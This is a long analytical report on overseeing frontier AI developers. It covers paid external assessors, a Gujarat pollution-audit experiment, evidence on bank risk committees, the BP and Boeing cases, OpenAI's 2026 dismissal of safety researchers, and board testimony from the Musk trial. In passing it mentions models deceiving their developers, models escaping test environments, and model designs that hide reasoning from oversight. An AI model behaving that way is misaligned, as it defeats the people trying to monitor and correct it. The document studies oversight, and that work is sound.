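Payment influences assessors most when a result is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to interpret an unclear result in the client's favor, perhaps without noticing.

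The company may also control publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. The contracts treated the output of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and their own terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is reasonable. However, if a company approves reassuring reports within days and argues over worrying ones for months, the public will mostly see reassuring reports at launch. Apollo Research obtained better terms a year later.

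### The experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on these conflicts comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who takes pollution readings on three visits and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test what happened when plants lost control over their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

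The system already had safeguards, since the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the average price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

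The sample consisted of all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit and without warning.
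- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat checks at a sample of plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups.

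| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. They didn't end false reporting, since auditors still found suspiciously many plants just inside the dust limit. (The researchers counted a reading as "just below" if it was between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

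Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come just from recruiting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for anyone designing AI audits, because changing the rules is easier than finding more honest auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants improved most, but the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the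 researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced pollution because they expected the regulator to act on more truthful reports. The regulator had cut off the utilities of roughly 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had some effect of their own. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor who fears a repeat check still has a reason to keep a reputation for leniency.

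### What could carry over to AI

Random assignment and pooled fees stop a company from rewarding a lenient assessor, and they don't require an agreed measure of danger. Random assignment would be harder with AI assessors than it was in Gujarat, where the experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all doing much the same job. A group that studies biological weapons can't replace one that studies whether models deceive their developers. Still, a random draw between even two or three qualified groups would make leniency a less reliable way to win work.

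Repeat checks could work for AI assessments where a second team can make the same measurement. For example, the team could rerun a capability test on the same version of a model with the same tools, or compare the dates in an adherence assessment with the access logs. The company would have to preserve the tested version and give the second team access to it.

Accuracy payments would be much harder to copy. An instrument can measure dust in the air, for which Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but nobody has an instrument for measuring the chance that people will lose control of a model. Competent assessors can honestly disagree about the same evidence. A fund could pay them for agreeing with a second assessor, but this would reward them for guessing what other experts think, and anyone who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would lose money.

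The American arrangements also leave out the regulator's role in the experiment. Gujarat's auditors reported to an agency that could close a plant, while AI assessors under the White House accord report to a committee of the company's own board.

### Who pays the evaluators?

OpenAI pays assessors in cash or by subsidising their use of its models, and says some decline payment. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, has had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Transluce is also a nonprofit, and Apollo Research started out on charitable grants. Goodfire is a venture-backed start-up whose investors in 2025 included Anthropic, so one of the four groups now assessing OpenAI has a financial tie to a rival company. Commercial audit firms normally earn their fees from the companies they examine.

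Funding evaluators through donations removes the conflict of being paid by the companies they assess, but may create others. Donors may own shares in AI companies, or may give because they are convinced that AI is extremely dangerous and would be disappointed by a report that found little danger. An evaluator who refuses all payment still needs access, which the company can withdraw.

This makes it difficult to apply the EU code's rule against financial, operational and management dependence. An evaluator with one big client would probably fail the financial part. METR's team at Anthropic might pass that part, but it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, so its operational independence is debatable.

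The evaluators are also tiny compared with the companies. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition for slower AI development were 8–10% of the leading developers' staff. That would mean those developers employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people in total. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, and METR has six at Anthropic.

The field is so small that the same people often deal with each other in new roles. Ryan Greenblatt publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack before METR hired him as a contractor to help with the investigation, and METR has since made him an employee. This doesn't mean he was biased, and few people could have done the work, but an accounting firm would probably have looked for someone who hadn't already taken a position.

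### The October dismissals

Assessors also need the company's staff to tell them where to look. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

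Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He told colleagues he worried that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Balesni had campaigned against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning, and he says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss this with Greenblatt.

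On 1 September, the news site The Information described a new technique that made the reasoning of OpenAI's model Astra less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

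Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Both deny sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove almost a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

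OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. It told KJZZ's partner NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that their conduct went beyond contact with an outside evaluation group. It also said it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

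Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both sides might be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with evaluators, especially if the rule is unclear. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz considers such rules an important early test of the company in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

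METR was among the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, although Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it. Some of the new rules are restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

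OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. People on a list of approved contacts at least know that they can safely talk to assessors. But an employee who has noticed something wrong and isn't on the list can't tell an assessor any details until the company has found out. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, should share information with METR by default, except in excluded categories such as the design of the models.

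OpenAI also has a Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), that protects employees who raise safety issues. But the company and its former researchers disagree about whether this case involved raising concerns or mishandling secrets. A policy that protects only raising concerns won't reassure an employee who expects the company to decide which it was.

### Which remedies might work?

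The White House accord does not define assessors' qualifications or independence. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, outside review of assessors' work, disclosure of their commercial ties before they start and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so strict entry requirements could bring her company business and make it harder for small nonprofits to enter the field.

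Her argument still has merit, for instance where she warns against firms judging controls they helped to design. This could become a problem with Goodfire, which will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help fix them. ITPro reports that the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI later asked Goodfire whether those models were safe, Goodfire would partly be assessing fixes it had helped to make.

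Accreditation can keep out incompetent assessors, but like California's proposed registry, it doesn't change who chooses and pays them. Gujarat's auditors were all certified, yet under the old rules they filed false reports on a large scale.

Gujarat's three-year limit was also a form of rotation. A lenient auditor who has to leave one plant can use that reputation to win work at another, so rotation probably needs someone other than the client to choose the replacement. Rotation would also be expensive in AI, where a new team might spend months learning how a company's systems work. Rules on job changes would be cheaper. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures.

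Having a third party assign assessors addresses the conflict of interest most directly, but it is unclear who that party should be. The Frontier Model Forum would be an awkward choice because the companies fund and run it. A government agency would be independent of the companies, but might favour some of them for political reasons. Anthropic uses a compromise that other companies could copy without waiting for a law: its trust approves the reviewers of its risk reports, though Anthropic still proposes them.

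Pooled fees raise a similar problem if contributions are voluntary, because a company that dislikes a report can threaten to stop contributing. Contributions should therefore be compulsory or fixed for several years. A more modest step is to pay assessors before anyone knows the result. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require payment up front. This stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the client can still choose another agency next time.

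An assessor's right to publish protects findings that already exist. It works best when the publication date is agreed at the start, so the company can't delay an unfavorable report until after the launch. It doesn't stop the company from setting a narrow scope or choosing a friendly assessor.

Legal protection could cover both evaluators and the employees who talk to them. Under the EU code, companies are already expected not to take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules when they study a released model. California's SB 53 provides a reporting channel for a developer's own staff, but an outside assessor would have to rely mainly on the contract. A law can stop a company from suing an evaluator more easily than it can make the company renew an agreement. Companies that want to show they won't punish assessors for bad findings could fix the assessor's fee and access for three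 years in advance, so that the assessor wouldn't lose either after a harsh report in the first year.

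## What have board committees, risk officers and internal audit achieved in other industries?

A company that protects its assessors can still ignore what they report. Other industries have had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so researchers have been able to study their effects. The best data come from American banks, because they describe their governance in public filings and their share prices give a rough daily measure of their risk. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 also tested them all at once.

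### Banks with strong risk functions

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studies 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, it combines six facts about each bank into one score. Four are about the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board committee that handles risk has worked in finance, and whether that committee meets more often than the average one.

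They compared this score with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 or 13 days a year. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce the average loss on those days from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%, a useful but modest improvement. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits during it.

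Having a risk officer can't have been enough, because all the banks had one by 2008, the worst year of the crisis, up from only 40% in 1994. The officer's standing varied much more. Over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank in only about a fifth of the yearly observations.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared the governance of 372 US banks in 2006, including whom the risk officer reported to, with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank lost 38% of its share value. Returns were 24 to 33 percentage points better where the risk officer reported directly to the board, and 28 to 37 points worse where the officer reported to the chief executive.

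These differences are huge, but people who want risk officers to report to the board could easily make too much of them. Aebi and colleagues knew the reporting lines at only 85 banks. A risk officer reported to the board at seven of those and to the chief executive at six, so one or two unusual banks could change the result a lot.

In the full sample, banks with a risk committee did no better than those without. Among the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee would have to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than one without a committee. The average committee met about four times.

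### Why the correlation can mislead

A cautious bank may choose both safer investments and a powerful risk officer. Its shares would then hold up well in a crisis even if the officer achieved nothing.

Suppose strong risk functions have no effect on banks' losses, and there are equal numbers of cautious and bold banks. Cautious banks lose 3% on their worst days and bold ones lose 6%. If 80% of the cautious banks but only 20% of the bold ones have a strong risk function, banks with one will lose 3.6% on average (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6), and the others will lose 5.4%. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that strong risk functions cut losses by a third.

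The error can also run in the opposite direction, making a good risk function look useless or even harmful. If troubled banks hire risk officers after heavy losses, or banks that plan to take large risks hire them in advance, risk officers will be most common at the riskiest banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself at other times, which controls for lasting differences in how cautious banks are. It doesn't control for changes within a bank, such as a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. They ran further tests for such changes and concluded that these couldn't explain the whole result, but conceded that their effect is very hard to separate from the risk officer's.

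The same study found that the banks with the worst losses in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk functions over the following decade and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. This gives little support to the idea that banks learn from disasters. It also suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable, which makes it more likely that caution, rather than the risk function itself, explains why banks with strong risk functions did better.

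### What happened when the law required them

A law that forces companies to adopt a structure comes closer to an experiment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate risk committee on the board. Rules under the Act required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Of the 52 banks that were above the $10 billion threshold both when the Act passed and when the size test applied, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 had to create one. The researchers compared the change in the volatility of daily share returns between these two groups. Both groups were subject to the Act's other rules, so if committees reduce risk, it should have fallen further at the 14. Risk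 fell in both groups, but slightly more at the banks that already had committees.

A weakness of that comparison is that risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards. But the researchers still found no benefit from the new committees when they left out 2008 and 2009. They also found no clear difference between banks just above the $10 billion threshold and smaller ones that had no committee.

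Volatility at the banks that had to appoint a risk officer rose, relative to the other large banks, by about 23% of its usual level. However, only four banks had to appoint one, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the two crisis years were excluded.

The published version of the study extends the data to 2018. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers ran 120 versions of their analysis. The required structure was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them and significantly higher risk in 14%. They found no significant effect in the other 83%.

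With so few affected banks, the study can't rule out a modest benefit. Its results also apply only to banks that hadn't wanted a committee. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also finds no fall in risk at banks that the Act forced to adopt a committee. Banks that had set up committees voluntarily had lower risk, especially where the members knew more about risk. In interviews, the researchers found that committees actively monitor management and do more than approve its proposals, although the tasks regulators impose on them get in the way.

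These findings fit two explanations. Committees may work only when directors want them to, and otherwise be a formality. Or careful banks may be more likely to have committees, which add little to the care those banks would have taken anyway. Under either explanation, we shouldn't expect a mandate alone to make a reluctant company safer.

A risk function can also increase risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have taken more risk because they felt better supervised. They cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used derivatives, contracts that can carry large hidden risks, more after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell and colleagues attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to do something risky.

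| Study | Sample and period | Outcome | Estimate | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 US bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Average share price fall on the worst 5% of days | 5.4% to 13.2% lower for a score one standard deviation higher | Correlation, with some comparisons of each bank with itself |
| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks (reporting lines for 85), July 2007–December 2008 | Share returns | 24 to 33 points better if the risk officer reports to the board | Correlation with governance in 2006 |
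| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 US banks, 2005–2015 | Mainly the volatility of share returns | No reduction in risk | Before and after a legal requirement, and either side of its size threshold |
| Stulz and colleagues | US banks with required and voluntary committees | Bank risk | No fall after required adoption; lower risk with voluntary committees | Comparison of required and voluntary adoption |

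All of these outcomes are mostly about the bank and its shareholders. Few of them capture what a bank's collapse costs everyone else.

### Accounts, violations and injuries

Most research on auditing is about whether a company's accounts are accurate. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the managers of listed US companies to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The company has to disclose any "material weakness", a flaw in the controls serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts.

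Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million got extra time to comply with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared similar companies on either side of this threshold. He found that the requirement made reported profits more conservative, as its designers had intended, but that it was also expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

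This is more encouraging than the evidence on bank committees, perhaps because the controls act directly on what Iliev measured. Requiring a second person to approve an accounting entry can directly affect the accounts, while a risk committee could affect a bank's share price only through many intermediate steps.

Fixing weak financial controls also seems to make companies' accounts more reliable. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) found that companies that disclosed weak controls had less reliable accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on estimates instead of cash. Accruals became more reliable at companies whose auditors later confirmed that the weaknesses had been fixed.

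But companies often disclose weak controls too late. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, and found that only a minority had disclosed the weakness while the accounts were wrong. A company's statement in its annual report that its controls work is therefore limited evidence that they do, even when a detailed law and an experienced audit profession support it.

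The evidence on internal audit is weaker, since researchers can rarely observe it directly. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) found that companies with better internal audit functions manipulated their reported profits less. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found that managers were less likely to commit misconduct where internal audit was better. Both findings are correlations, and honest managers may well be more willing to pay for good auditors.

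Using internal audit as a training ground for future managers can also weaken it. An auditor who hopes to join the research department next year has a reason not to antagonise its head. *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) found less reliable accounts at companies that use internal audit this way.

None of these audit studies measured physical harm. The Gujarat experiment came closer by measuring pollution, and plants under the new audit rules polluted less, but it tested outside auditors whose reports went to a regulator. There is also good evidence on government inspectors. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces in hazardous industries that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection. Compared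 with similar workplaces that were not inspected, their injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its five American refineries. Former secretary of state James Baker led the panel, which reported in January 2007.

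BP had audits and a board committee whose work covered safety, but the panel found that BP's safety systems worked much less well than the company believed. One cause was that BP tracked injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents, and treated a declining injury rate as a sign of safety. That rate is a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks, because a refinery can have very few falls or vehicle accidents in the years before an explosion.

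The panel also criticised the audits, which mainly checked whether the refineries had the management systems that the law required. BP didn't appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems made the refineries safe, so they were closer to adherence assessments than to adequacy assessments. BP also sometimes failed to fix the problems the audits found, and later audits found them again.

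The directors had monitored safety using information from management. The panel concluded that the board had not ensured that management put an effective safety system in place. It recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board for at least five years, and BP appointed one. The monitor's job covered only the panel's recommendations on refineries. In April 2010 an explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling an offshore well for BP.

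### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes and before the Delaware court let the shareholders' case proceed. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, became its chair, and its remit covered manufacturing as well as design. Boeing also set up a safety organisation whose head reported to both the committee and the chief engineer. On paper, this structure was close to what a governance expert would have asked for.

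On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so the fuselage could be repaired, but nobody recorded the removal. That record should have led to an inspection when the panel was put back. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

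A committee of directors could have asked whether staff reliably recorded the removal of parts and whether anyone checked, though it was never going to notice four missing bolts itself. In February 2024, an expert panel that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had appointed before the accident reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had very different impressions of the company's safety culture. If the managers' impression was wrong, managers who reported directly to the board would only have given directors the same wrong impression sooner.

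For over four years, Boeing had a committee with the right name, remit and reporting line while a serious weakness persisted in its factory. The accident doesn't show that the committee was useless, since the committee may have prevented other failures and nobody knows how Boeing would have fared without it.

After the accident, the FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft and stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX. Although the NTSB found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to the accident, the agency could still impose restrictions that Boeing's managers couldn't avoid by persuading their own board.

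### What the better cases have in common

Direct reporting to the board appears in several of the more hopeful cases, but the evidence for it is weak. The sample used by Aebi and colleagues included only seven banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and Boeing's experience shows that direct reporting doesn't help if the person reporting doesn't know what is happening. There is still a good reason to want it, because a risk officer who needs the chief executive's approval to speak may stay silent.

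The evidence that authority matters is somewhat better. Ellul and Yerramilli's score gives a lot of weight to the risk officer's rank and pay, which are rough signs of influence. BP's repeated audit findings also support the point, since the auditors could identify a problem but somebody else had to spend the money to fix it.

The right kind of expertise also seems to help. EconPol's *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) describes research finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller losses in the crisis. Stulz and colleagues found something similar for knowledge of risk. But Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from banking and insurance did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Directors who had succeeded in finance may have shared the industry's enthusiasm for the investments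 that later collapsed. An AI company that fills its safety committee with distinguished AI researchers could have the same problem.

The best evidence is for an outside regulator, because California chose workplaces at random and Gujarat's experiment randomised the audit rules. But regulators can fail. *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023) reports that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all had separate risk committees before they collapsed in 2023. All three also had government supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough.

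### Why AI is a harder case

Banks have a new share price every trading day and workplace injuries are common, so researchers have plenty of data for studying oversight in those settings. AI catastrophes would be rare, and only a few companies could cause them. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If better oversight halved each company's yearly risk, this would rise to 0.995^50, or about 78%. A decade without a catastrophe would be only about 1.3 times as likely with the better oversight as without it, so it would be weak evidence that the oversight worked.

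Researchers could instead count smaller events, such as security breaches or models that escape their test environments, but such counts can mislead. BP's injury rate measured something worth reducing, but it was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Similarly, an AI company might reduce the number of harmful answers its chatbot gives without making theft of the model any less likely. Near misses of the same kind as the feared catastrophe should be more informative, though a company that looks for them carefully will find more and appear less safe.

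Past results are also a weaker guide because the technology changes. The bank studies could follow much the same kind of institution for a decade or more. An AI company's models may gain new capabilities several times a year, so internal auditors who assessed chatbots well might not know what to look for in agents that run their own experiments.

The lack of agreed standards may matter most for auditing. Auditors who check controls under Sarbanes-Oxley can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules and have a legal definition of a material weakness. Even so, most of the companies that Rice and Weber studied had not disclosed their weak controls in time. Auditors of frontier AI have no comparable rules for deciding when a capability test is good enough or how much risk is acceptable after a company adds safeguards.

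Without waiting for such rules, the boards of AI companies could ask how many serious audit findings are overdue for repair and how many had appeared in an earlier audit. These numbers would not measure how likely a catastrophe is. But BP's directors could have asked for both before the Texas City explosion, and the answers should have worried them more than the injury rate did.

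## Have boards changed what AI companies decided?

BP's directors could have asked better questions, but that would have mattered only if the board had then made management act differently. Since 2023, AI companies have delayed or dropped several releases and training runs for what they describe as safety reasons. It is harder to establish whether directors influenced those decisions.

### A test for each case

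Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. **Did the decision differ from the plan?** A board that approves a launch on the date management proposed may have examined it closely, but it hasn't changed the decision.
2. **Did the board or one of its committees cause the change?** Directors may only have approved something that executives had already decided.
3. **Did the change cost the company something?** A company gives up little by delaying a model that customers would have disliked.
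4. **Can outsiders verify it?** Sworn testimony or a document held by someone else is better evidence than a company's announcement.

The second question is usually the hardest to answer. Suppose that in the invented biological weapons case, the chief scientific officer hears about the 64% score on Monday and postpones the launch. On Thursday the board votes to postpone it too. The company changed its plan at some cost, and the minutes record a vote, but the launch would have been postponed even without the board's vote.

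Outsiders seldom know what a company would have decided without its board, so they often have to rely on the order of events. If an accident, a series of resignations or a government's threat came before the decision, that may explain it better than anything the directors did.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

Much of the public evidence about OpenAI's board comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Sam Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The witnesses testified under oath, but each side called witnesses it hoped would help its case.

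Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director until November 2023, told the court that the board had little confidence in the information it received. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the directors were not told about the decision to launch ChatGPT to the public, and they were concerned that Sam Altman had not disclosed possible conflicts of interest. McCauley described a pattern of Altman misleading the board, including lying to another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner, a fellow director who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy.

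If that account is right, nobody asked the directors about the ChatGPT launch, so they had no chance to change the decision, though they might well have approved it.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, told the court that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. That board was a panel for reviewing models, not a board of directors. Campbell didn't think this model posed a great risk, but she was concerned that OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more dangerous.

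Microsoft ran the Indian test without the review, so the review did not change it. But the episode did affect the directors' view of management, and TechCrunch calls it one of the red flags that led them to dismiss Altman.

Mira Murati described another attempt to avoid the panel. She testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A company could guard against this with fairly little effort by having its lawyers send such opinions straight to the reviewers.

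Altman disputed the general accusation, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Because Musk's case was about the company's charitable mission, the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his directors.

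### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Altman returned five days after the board dismissed him, and the directors who had opposed him then gave up their seats. McCauley testified that the board gave in when employees began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him. At the time of the dismissal, employees were being offered a chance to sell some of their shares. They may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, but many also stood to lose money if the company fell apart.

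OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, the firm concluded that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They had acted quickly and had not told important stakeholders in advance, carried out a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety, security or the pace of development.

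This is compatible with McCauley's account. The directors may have had no particular dangerous model in mind and still believed that they couldn't oversee safety with a chief executive they didn't trust. Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence, because they have only the company's summary.

By the four-part test, the board certainly caused a costly, visible change, but the change lasted less than a week and concerned who ran the company. There is no sign that it altered a decision about a model. The board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company could hardly operate without its staff and Microsoft, and both wanted him back.

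McCauley concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. She told the court that leaving such decisions to one chief executive, when the public good is at stake, is "very suboptimal".

### Two delays requested by a committee

The trial also produced the best evidence that a board committee has changed decisions about models. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, he also described many other occasions when the committee's requests for information or data ended up delaying a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

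If Kolter is right, the models came out later than planned because of the committee, which answers the first two questions. It is much harder to judge how much the company gave up, because he didn't name the models, say how long the delays lasted or explain what worried the committee. The company would give up far less by waiting two days for a report than by waiting two months for a new safeguard.

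Kolter and OpenAI both had an interest in convincing the court that his committee works. But he testified under oath about events that other people at the company could contradict, so his testimony is much better evidence than a press release.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they were willing to accept. Insisting on an expensive delay despite strong opposition would have been clearer proof of the committee's independence.

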